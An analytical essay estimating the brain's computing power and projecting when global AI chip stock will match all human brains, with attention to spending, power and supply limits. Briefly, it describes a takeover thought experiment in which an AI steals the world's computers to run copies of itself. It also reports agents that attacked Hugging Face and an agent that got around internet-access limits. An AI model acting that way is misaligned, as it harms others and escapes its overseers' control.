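The brain's energy supply may limit how much computing it can do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it performs a FLOP. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal machine with the brain's energy supply could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erases eight bits, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if it erases as many as the multiplication circuits of real chips do.

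Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a higher limit of 1.6 × 10²² erasures a second, because it uses less than half the true energy per bit erased at body temperature. Sandberg also suggests that the brain runs far below the limit. In a simple model of neurons, each spike loses about one bit, so at one spike a second per neuron the brain would lose only about 10¹¹ bits a second.

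None of this strictly proves that 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. The brain's operations need not resemble FLOP, and a system can in theory do any amount of computing while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because several of the physicists and neuroscientists he consulted were confident that it doesn't.

### Communication inside the brain

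The remaining method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, starts from the traffic between neurons. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that traffic in traversed edges per second, or TEPS, the unit of a benchmark in which a computer follows links through a huge random network. In the brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as one link followed. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and got between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The fastest machine on the benchmark in 2014 reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the low end of that range.

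AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* then converts this into computing speed. Eight supercomputers performed between 500 and 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, and at that ratio the brain would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The communication figure multiplies synapses by firing rates, just as Carlsmith does, although AI Impacts describes it as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. The conversion replaces his 1 to 100 FLOP per spike with 500 to 600, a number that reflects how engineers build supercomputers.

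Taking all four methods together, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. A single H100 would be as fast as two brains if a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but matching one brain would take about 500,000 H100s if it needs 10²¹. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough, because a synapse seems to have only a small number of distinguishable strengths, so the 8-bit speeds that Epoch AI uses are the right ones to compare. He warns that his experts were not a representative sample, and that those who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower figures.

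### Copying a brain and matching it

Some of the largest published figures are for the computing needed to emulate a brain, not just to reproduce its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would contain the real memory.

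Emulation can take far more computing, depending on the level of detail. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a model that tracks the spikes of individual neurons, 10²² for one that also tracks electrical currents and voltages along the cells, and 10²⁵ for one that also includes the chemistry inside them. Tracking single molecules would take 10⁴³. Most participants at a 2007 workshop on emulation thought the necessary detail lay somewhere between the spikes and the chemistry, but they were mostly people already interested in copying brains. Carlsmith points out that the method used for the other levels would give 10¹⁹ for the spiking model, so even the 10¹⁸ figure is uncertain.

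Matching a brain's abilities can take less computing than copying the brain, because a computer can use a better method. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person an hour and a computer almost no time. He treats the brain as proof that its level of efficiency is possible, and expects machines could do the same mental tasks with far less computing. Kurzweil made a similar distinction. He thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second enough to match human abilities, but allowed up to 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's personality, assuming a thousand calculations for each spike at a synapse.

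Which figure applies depends on where the software comes from. If researchers train AI systems on tasks, or find the principles that brains use, the lower figures apply. If the only route to human abilities is to scan a brain and run the copy without understanding it, the computer must reproduce every detail that might matter, and 10²² or more becomes plausible. Anyone who uses a lower figure to predict when machine intelligence will arrive, but expects the software to come from brain scans, therefore has to explain how the scans would yield a simplified design.

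The estimates surveyed in *Global computing capacity* range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s and include both kinds of figure. Their median, 10¹⁸, is a thousand times Carlsmith's best guess. This median is of limited use because the writers were estimating different things, and many of their estimates are not independent, since they multiplied synapses by firing rates in the same way. AI Impacts itself says that some of the published figures do not look credible.

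Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly reused older estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also starts with 10¹⁵ but raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and allows for a hundredfold error in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says the question has no canonical answer. Their agreement is weak support for the figures, since two of the three papers start from the same report.

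A new calculation in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by a second method. The first range multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. That firing rate is the fastest a neuron could reach, given the short pause it needs after each spike. Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second would bring the result down to about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. As with Kurzweil's estimate, the firing rate explains most of the difference.

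### Is FLOP/s the right unit?

A more basic objection is that the brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so its speed in FLOP/s is meaningless. One reader of AI Impacts' page on the subject pointed out that simulating a few large molecules and the couple of thousand smaller ones around them takes a powerful computer, while a cheap chip can perfectly emulate a Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. Yet the molecules do no more useful computing than the Z80. The computing power needed to imitate a system is therefore a poor measure of how much computing the system does.

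Carlsmith largely accepts this. He thinks that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has no single meaning, much as there is no number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge. But he only needs to estimate a speed that is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and such a speed can exist even if the brain does not do arithmetic. This defends his estimate but limits what one can conclude from it. A total of ten billion "brain equivalents" means that computers would be fast enough to do the work of ten billion brains if they ran software at least as efficient as the models behind the estimate. AI systems that work differently might need much less compute or much more.

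A computer also needs enough memory. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 12,500 H100s to hold that much, although a single H100 is as fast as two brains by Carlsmith's figure. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and at that minimum, 10¹⁴ synapses would still require about 700 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing speed, are now the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. Cheaper, slower storage could hold the data, but the processors would then spend most of their time waiting for it.

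AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives very different estimates depending on the unit. Hardware to match the brain cost between $100,000 and $3 × 10¹⁶ when measured by computing speed, between $200 million and $7 billion when measured by communication (in TEPS), and between $300 and $3,000 when measured by long-term storage. The communication range is far narrower than the computing speed range because spikes between neurons are easier to count than operations inside them. That is a good argument for using TEPS, but TEPS ignores everything that happens within a neuron. The benchmark's networks also have about 32 links per point, while the brain has several thousand synapses per neuron, though AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little.

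Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough memory and communication, so his figure is a speed that is probably enough if nothing else is in short supply. That is reasonable for his purpose, but dividing the world's FLOP/s by 10¹⁵ does not show how many minds the existing machines could run. The chips would also need the right memory and connections, and buyers choose those to suit today's AI models.

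*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a forum post, argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about what a single gaming graphics card can perform, is a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI. A commenter replied that such cards reach that speed only on dense blocks of numbers, with few zeros among them. But brain activity is extremely sparse. If each neuron spikes about once a second, only about one synapse in a thousand receives a spike in any given millisecond. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, almost all of them pointless. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, and some chip designers are trying to make chips that skip the zeros. Until they succeed, a brain-like program could need ordinary AI chips with 100 to 1,000 times the rated speed his best guess suggests, even if that guess is right about the amount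 of useful work.

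## Calculating when computers match all human brains

The crossing date is when the world's compute stock equals the combined computing power of all living people's brains. Anyone can calculate it from figures for the current stock, its growth rate and the computing power of one brain.

### The formula

Let C be the compute stock on the day someone counts it, T its doubling time, N the number of people and B the brain equivalent. After a time t, the stock is C × 2^(t/T). All human brains together are worth N × B. At the crossing the two are equal:

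C × 2^(t/T) = N × B

Dividing both sides by C leaves 2^(t/T) = N × B / C. The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log₂, is the number of doublings that lead from 1 to that number, so log₂ 8 is 3. Taking it on both sides and multiplying by T gives:

t = T × log₂(N × B / C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and T is the time each doubling takes. The crossing date is the date of the count plus t.

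Firms had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, all of these chips were running by the end of March 2026. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so C is 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. With Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for B, each H100e matches one brain and the stock matches about 20 million. The world has about 8.2 billion people, 410 times as many, so the stock would have to double about 8.7 times (log₂ 410) to match all human brains. That would take about five years at seven months per doubling, the trend that Epoch AI fitted to chip sales since 2022, or about 17 years at two years per doubling.

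The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's main range and for the more extreme figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s. It uses doubling times of seven months, nine months (Epoch AI's figure for sales since 2024), 14 months (Hilbert and López's figure for all computers from 1986 to 2007) and two years.

| FLOP/s per brain | Brains that 20 million H100e match | Doublings needed | T = 7 months | T = 9 months | T = 14 months | T = 2 years |
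|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 billion | 2.0 | mid-2027 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 8.7 | early 2031 | late 2032 | mid-2036 | mid-2043 |
| 10¹⁷ | 200,000 | 15.3 | early 2035 | late 2037 | early 2044 | late 2056 |
| 10²¹ | 20 | 28.6 | late 2042 | late 2047 | mid-2059 | mid-2083 |

### Which errors matter

A tenfold error in B or C changes the number of doublings by log₂ 10, or 3.3, which moves the crossing by less than two years at seven months per doubling. Smaller changes to the inputs have little effect. Counting the H100 at its 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, brings the date forward by seven months. A population of ten billion would delay it by two months, and adding 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the world's phones would bring it forward by about two months.

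An error in T has a much larger effect because the wait is proportional to T. If the doubling time is nine months instead of seven, the crossing comes 17 months later, which is the same delay as if the brain needed five or six times more computing than Carlsmith guessed. In the table, going from seven months to two years in the 10¹⁵ row delays the crossing by 12 years, while a ten-thousandfold increase from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ in the seven-month column delays it by less than eight.

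The defenders' argument is strongest here. Neuroscientists may never agree on how much computation a brain does, but at recent growth rates, computers would match all human brains before 2050 even if each brain does 10²¹ FLOP/s. Anyone who expects this to happen after the lifetime of today's children has to argue that growth will slow.

Epoch AI's confidence interval for the doubling time, six to eight months, puts the date when computers match all human brains between mid-2030 and the start of 2032. That range assumes a constant growth rate, but the doubling time of sales has roughly doubled since 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales in July 2026.

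Strictly, the formula needs the doubling time of the stock rather than of sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew threefold in 2025, which means it doubled every 7.6 months, but slower growth in sales will lengthen the doubling time.

Suppose that the next doubling takes nine months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before. With B at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the crossing comes in late 2035 instead of late 2032. With B at 10¹⁷, it comes around 2051 instead of 2037. A hundredfold error in the brain figure therefore shifts the date by 15 years, compared with five years under steady exponential growth. If firms kept buying as many chips every year as they did in 2025, about 13 million H100e, the stock would need more than 600 years to reach 8.2 billion, and in practice it would never get there because the chips would wear out.

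T also depends on how computing power is measured. A newer index, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, rates hardware by how well it runs AI models, accounting for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. By this measure, the capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 5.5 and 8.7 months, a difference of more than two years over 8.7 doublings. It is unclear which rate belongs in the formula, because B is a speed in FLOP/s and nobody has estimated the brain's capacity on the newer index.

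### Earlier versions of the calculation

In their first tally, published in 2011, Hilbert and López remarked that the world's general-purpose computers of 2007, at 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, were in the range of the nerve impulses in a single human brain, which they put at 10¹⁷ a second at most. By that comparison, the computers together equalled between 1 and 64 brains. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, and counting one instruction as one FLOP, they equalled 6,400 brains. Most of the difference comes from Hilbert and López's use of a maximum firing rate, as with Kurzweil's brain figure.

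Katja Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, used AI Impacts' figures to estimate how many minds an AI would gain if, as in the classic takeover story, it stole most of the world's computers to run more of itself. Dividing the hardware range of 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s by the median brain estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s gives 200 to 1,500 brains. If the stolen hardware ran copies of human minds at that efficiency, the AI would gain about as many minds as a company that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages, for which Grace's example was Facebook.

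Even with the smallest estimate of the brain's computing power, 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the hardware matched at most 50 million brains, less than 1% of the world's population. With the largest estimate, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, it matched a tiny fraction of one brain.

Grace also projected the count forward, mostly at 25% a year, the top of AI Impacts' range for growth since 2007. With the median brain estimate, the number of machine brains was still below the world's population after fifty years. Putting her higher hardware figure into the formula shows that the count needed 22 doublings to reach the 2016 population of about 7.4 billion. At 25% a year, a doubling takes 3.1 years, so the count would reach that population around 2085. At 86% a year, the fastest growth rate she knew of for related hardware and one she did not expect to last, it would do so around 2041. Grace told readers not to trust fifty-year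 projections of hardware growth, but said she preferred "sketchy projections over none".

If she had used Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the hardware of the time would have been equivalent to 200,000 to 1.5 million brains, and the thief would have been more formidable.

### What the crossing leaves out

No known effect of AI begins on the crossing date, or as the stock grows from the equivalent of half of humanity to twice humanity. At seven months per doubling, that growth takes 14 months. The date also depends on choosing all living people as the standard of comparison, and other choices are just as reasonable. The stock matches a tenth of humanity 3.3 doublings earlier. Anyone who thinks the decisive change will be AI doing AI research might compare the stock with the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI's 2025 essay *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts at around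 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. The current stock of twenty million brain equivalents is already 2,000 times that number.

Defenders can reply that they only need a landmark. Once machines can do more computation than all human brains, it is hard to believe that machine thinking would be only a minor addition to human thinking. This reply is fair if the chips are being used for thinking.

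Unlike people, chips can run day and night. A chip as fast as one brain, running at full speed around the clock, could do the work of three people who each work eight hours a day. But chips that run AI models fall far short of full speed, partly because they spend so much time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gets between 5% and 30% of the peak speed out of its chips when it runs models. At those rates, the chip would do the work of between 0.15 and 0.9 of a person, so the longer hours do not fully make up for the lost speed.

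Only part of the stock runs the leading developers' models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that three of these developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. OpenAI used about 44% of its share to run models and the rest to train new ones and do experiments. If all three companies divide their chips this way and get 15% of the peak speed out of them, then taking 25% as their share of the stock leaves 330,000 of the 20 million brain equivalents for running their models (25% × 44% × 15%). If those proportions stayed the same, the computing power running their models would match all human brains nearly six doublings after the whole stock did, or about three and a half years later at seven months per doubling.

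### Counting AI workers by their output

The brain figure is the least certain number in the formula, and one can do without it by counting what AI systems produce. Epoch AI's essay did this for OpenAI's model GPT-5. It calls the result a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the steps are these:

1. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for running models, which at realistic speeds perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
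2. GPT-5 takes between 100 and 600 billion FLOP to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. The chips can therefore produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
3. As a check, people send ChatGPT around 4 billion messages a day, which implies about 20 trillion tokens a day from GPT-5. Combining both methods gives a median of 19 trillion.
4. People think at around 380 words a minute, which makes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens are the daily thinking of about 80 million people.

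Step 4 assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also made an estimate based on tasks instead of words. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks and records how long people need for the same work. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. An eight-hour working day then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two conversions and got a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

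Using the brain figure gives a much smaller count for the same chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so 10²⁵ FLOP a day equals about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's essay describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million workers, but the ratio is about 70. Part of that gap arises because the brain count assumes 24 hours of work a day and the worker count assumes eight. If both use eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million.

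Most of the remaining difference comes from the computation used per word. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person thinking 380 words a minute uses roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, while GPT-5 uses a few hundred billion. If GPT-5's tokens were as good as human ones, the 10¹⁵ estimate would be about 200 times too high for this kind of work. But GPT-5 needs more tokens than a person in METR's tasks, which offsets much of that advantage.

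OpenAI's 480,000 H100e were a small part of the world's 20 million. If all 20 million ran models as productively as OpenAI's chips did in 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate would scale to about 290 million workers, compared with 20 million by the brain method. The interval would run from 17 million workers to 12.5 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Counting by output could therefore put the date when computers match all human brains in the past, or leave it about where the brain method does.

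All of these totals cover only the tasks that AI systems can already do. GPT-5 could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include work that it could not do. Epoch AI argues that the count becomes more meaningful as AI systems take over a wider range of tasks, at least as a lower bound on their economic effect. The brain method instead aims to cover everything a person can do, but it assumes software that nobody has written yet.

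Other counts define a worker differently. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an analysis on the personal blog 01.me, estimates 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, about as many as Epoch AI had estimated for OpenAI alone some months before. It assumes that each worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, or about 100 per second over a 40-hour week, some 12 times the rate Epoch AI assigns to human thought. One of its three methods starts from AI providers' revenue of roughly $90 billion a year, so that method counts the workers customers pay for rather than those the chips could run.

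The count also depends on how fast each copy runs. *Counting AGIs*, a forum essay, quotes an estimate that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run at once, each producing ten words a second. AI 2027 forecasts that at the end of 2027 one leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 500 words a second each. It puts this at 50 times human thinking speed, which makes the copies equivalent to 50 million people. If people think at 380 words a minute, Epoch AI's figure, the copies would run at 79 times human speed and be equivalent to 79 million people. However, a million very fast workers would finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner than 50 or 79 million ordinary ones, but could attend only a million meetings at once.

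The most recent count, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, is based on memory instead of FLOP/s. It estimated that the high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory built into AI chips) shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Working 168 hours a week, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks. The brain method gives a similar figure for the end of 2027, when 20 million H100e would have grown to between 100 and 160 million, each counted as one brain, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, which anyone can download. The number of agents would then be close to the number of people about three years before the date in the 10¹⁵ row of the table, but this comparison doesn't account for how much of a person's work each of those agents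 could do.

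## What keeps the doubling going and what can stop it

If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the stock of AI chips has to double fewer than nine more times to match all human brains. Whether it does depends on how much people spend on chips and how much computing each dollar buys. Both have been rising, but they have different limits. Spending depends on investors and ultimately on the size of the world economy. The computing a dollar buys depends on engineering, factory capacity and chipmakers' profit margins.

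### Spending and price-performance

Price-performance is the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys. The computing power that firms add to the stock in a year equals their spending on chips times price-performance. If spending rises by 60% and price-performance by 50%, firms buy 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 times as much computing power as the year before.

Epoch AI has estimated what buyers spent on AI chips each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars. Dividing those sums by the number of H100e sold gives an average price:

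| Year | Spending on AI chips | H100e sold | Average price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 1.3 million | $30,000 |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 5.3 million | $23,000 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 13 million | $15,000 |

Spending tripled in 2024 and rose by 63% in 2025, while price-performance rose by about 30% and then about 50%. Sales of computing power therefore grew about fourfold in 2024 and about 2.5-fold in 2025, and the slowdown came entirely from spending. The figures for 2023 cover only Nvidia and Google, but other makers sold little at the time.

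Epoch AI's own measure of price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), and by 91% in 2025. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. It rose faster than the table implies partly because Nvidia's B300 is faster than the older B200 at 4-bit arithmetic but not at 8-bit. If a brain-like program needs 8-bit numbers, as Carlsmith guessed, faster 4-bit arithmetic doesn't bring the crossing closer.

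Older data point to slower gains in performance per dollar. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. These figures imply that performance per dollar grew about 30% a year, the same rate Epoch AI uses for AI chips over the longer run. A forecaster can therefore defend any annual growth rate from 30% to 50%.

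Spending and price-performance also affect each other. When buyers compete for scarce chips, prices stay high and extra money buys less extra computing. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in the following year as firms moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that supply was again limiting purchases.

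Lower prices could also bring a one-time gain in computing power. Google pays its suppliers' costs and margins for its TPU v6e chip, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's much larger margin. As a result, a dollar spent on the v6e buys about 2.6 times as much performance as the average dollar spent on AI chips. If competition pushed all prices down to that level, the stock of computing power would gain about 1.4 doublings without better chips.

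### The spending ceiling

Four companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, account for much of the spending. For 2026 they planned about $725 billion in capital expenditure (capex, spending on buildings and equipment), 77% more than in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October they expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

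GWP is about $120 trillion a year. If data-centre spending starts at $725 billion and keeps growing by 77% a year, it will reach a tenth of today's GWP in about five years and all of it in about nine. The world couldn't spend its whole output on data centres. Even a tenth would be two-fifths of all investment, because the world invests about a quarter of GWP in everything from houses to railways. Growth at this rate must therefore end within a decade, and probably well before that.

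The firms are already running short of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capex of the four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian news site LaC News24, reports that these five firms issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Bank of America's analysts expect the big data-centre firms to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover. Spending would then rise by roughly 60%, if the analysts are counting the same firms.

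Borrowing can go on for some time if the customers' revenue grows fast enough. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI concluded from a case study of the company that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The leading developers can also grow for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. In an Epoch AI example, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the world's.

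AI capex from all sources was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of GWP. If it stops rising as a share of GWP, purchases of computing power can grow only as fast as GWP and price-performance combined. If GWP grows by 3% a year and price-performance by 49%, purchases grow by 53% a year and double every 19 or 20 months. If price-performance grows by 30% instead, they double every 28 or 29 months.

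The spending ceiling delays the crossing by less than one might expect. Suppose spending on chips rises by 70% in 2026, and from 2027 AI capex stays at 1% of GWP. Suppose also that a third of that capex, roughly the present share, goes to chips, which is $400 billion at first. Starting from 20 million H100e and an average price of $15,000, the stock matches all human brains around the start of 2037 if price-performance grows by 49% a year, or early in 2041 if it grows by 30%. If chips last only five years, these dates move back by about three months and one year, respectively. With steady nine-month doublings, the crossing would have come in late 2032, so the ceiling delays it by between four and nine years.

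The argument can therefore still hold if spending stops growing, but it fails if price-performance stops growing too, because chips would then wear out before the stock reached the crossing.

Defenders can reply that the ceiling itself could rise, because if AI makes the economy grow faster, a fixed share of GWP buys more chips, which make the economy grow faster still. This is coherent, but with price-performance growing by 49% a year, sales of computing power can keep growing 2.5-fold a year at a fixed share only if GWP grows by about 68% a year. Growth like that would already be a world-changing event. Someone who assumes it in order to keep the doubling time at nine months can't then cite the nine-month doublings as evidence that the event will happen. Epoch AI reaches a similar view of the leading developers, whose compute has been growing fourfold a year. Once they can no longer take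 chips from others, that pace would require capex to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI had dramatically sped up economic growth.

### One H100e for every person

Pricing the chips needed makes the size of the task easier to judge. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, one H100e matches one person, so matching everyone would take 8.2 billion of them. AI Impacts applied the same kind of cost test to Naik's projection. The prices and power ratings here come from Epoch AI's table of chip sales, and the power figures cover only the chips.

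| Chip | Price per H100e | Power per H100e | Cost of 8.2 billion | Power for 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $38,000 | 1,270 W | $312 trillion | 10,400 GW |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 700 W | $205 trillion | 5,700 GW |
| Nvidia B200 | $14,600 | 475 W | $120 trillion | 3,900 GW |
| Nvidia B300 | $17,000 | 554 W | $140 trillion | 4,500 GW |
| Google TPU v7 | $5,000 | 412 W | $41 trillion | 3,400 GW |

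At the price of a B300, the chips would cost $140 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The TPU figure is much lower mainly because it is Google's cost for its own chips rather than a market price. Servers, buildings and networks would add a lot to each of these totals.

The chips already in use give another estimate of power demand. The Decoder reports that the 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's January 2026 count needed over 10 GW, or about 0.67 kW each. At that rate, 8.2 billion H100e would draw about 5,500 GW, while the world's power stations produce about 3,500 GW on average. Epoch AI says a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because of cooling and other equipment. That brings the total to about 11,000 GW, about three times what the world's power stations produce.

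Nobody would build all of this with the chips of early 2026, so the power required depends on how fast chips improve. Between the A100, which went on sale in 2020, and the B200, which went on sale in late 2024, power per H100e fell by about a fifth a year, so computing per watt rose by roughly 25% a year. Supercomputers improved at about the same rate, with performance growing 2.5-fold a year and power needs twofold. On that trend, a crossing in late 2032 would take about 2,300 GW, two-thirds of the electricity the world now produces. A crossing in early 2037 would take about 950 GW, or a little over a quarter.

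Computing per watt seems to be rising faster at the largest data centres. Epoch AI finds that since 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. Computing per watt at the record sites has therefore risen by about 43% a year. If the whole stock improved at that rate, a crossing in late 2032 would need about 900 GW. But Nvidia's B300 draws more power than its B200 for the same 8-bit speed, so a newer chip is not always more efficient.

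Better chips therefore reduce the power needed from an impossible amount to a very large one, but only if the build-out is slow enough to use them. A faster build-out means buying more of the less efficient chips, so power limits early crossing dates more tightly than late ones.

### Factories, building sites and power lines

Even with enough money, companies may not be able to get enough chips. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, includes a compute forecast that treats these machines as the main bottleneck. Based on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, the forecast assumes that about 700 of them will exist by 2031. If the machines made only AI chips from 2026 on, they could produce enough for 780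 to 870 GW of data centres.

That allows a rough check on the earliest crossing dates. Suppose the roughly 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026 held 20 million H100e, and that computing per watt rises by 25% a year. Even 870 GW would then hold about 1.8 billion H100e in 2031, just over a fifth of the number needed. So the seven-month doubling time, which put the crossing in early 2031, would require more chips than the forecast supply of machines could make. The trend could continue only if chips improved much faster than 25% a year, or if ASML built many more machines.

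AI chips will get only part of that capacity, because phones and ordinary computers also need advanced chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit. If either is in short supply, finished processors can't be used. Money alone may not increase supply quickly, because a new factory takes years to build and its owner has to believe that demand will last.

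The chips also need data centres to house them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds 1.5 million H100e, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to hold 3.7 million by January 2028. Construction times make the near future easier to forecast, because anything due to open before late 2028 must already be under way and satellites can photograph it. Delays still happen, as when Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion in October because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

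Grid connections may be harder to speed up than buildings. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW of AI data centres by 2031, which means adding nearly 70 GW a year. World electricity output has recently grown by around 4% a year, or 140 GW, so AI would take about half of that growth. The scenario puts a little under 70% of AI compute in the United States, where it would use about 250 GW, half the country's current average electricity output. Developers can build their own gas turbines or solar farms instead of waiting for the grid, but this adds cost and requires equipment that is also in short supply.

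### Political brakes

People can also choose to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after finding that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused training and several other uses of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

These pauses stopped some uses of chips but did not stop anyone from buying them. The four big buyers set their spending record in the same quarter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and firms rent idle chips to other customers. A long pause could slow purchases, because the build-out depends on loans and lenders would become more cautious if the pause cut the developers' revenue.

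Limits on construction act more directly on the stock of computing power, but the effect of a local limit depends on what is scarce. Europe 2031 argues that more data centres in Europe would barely change the world total, because chip factories are already running near full capacity and the chips would otherwise be used elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a state or country that stops connecting data centres to its grid mostly moves them elsewhere while chips are the bottleneck. If power and sites become the bottleneck, each closed region reduces the total. Controlling the chip supply chain gives a government much more influence than controlling a single grid, because chips have few other sources.

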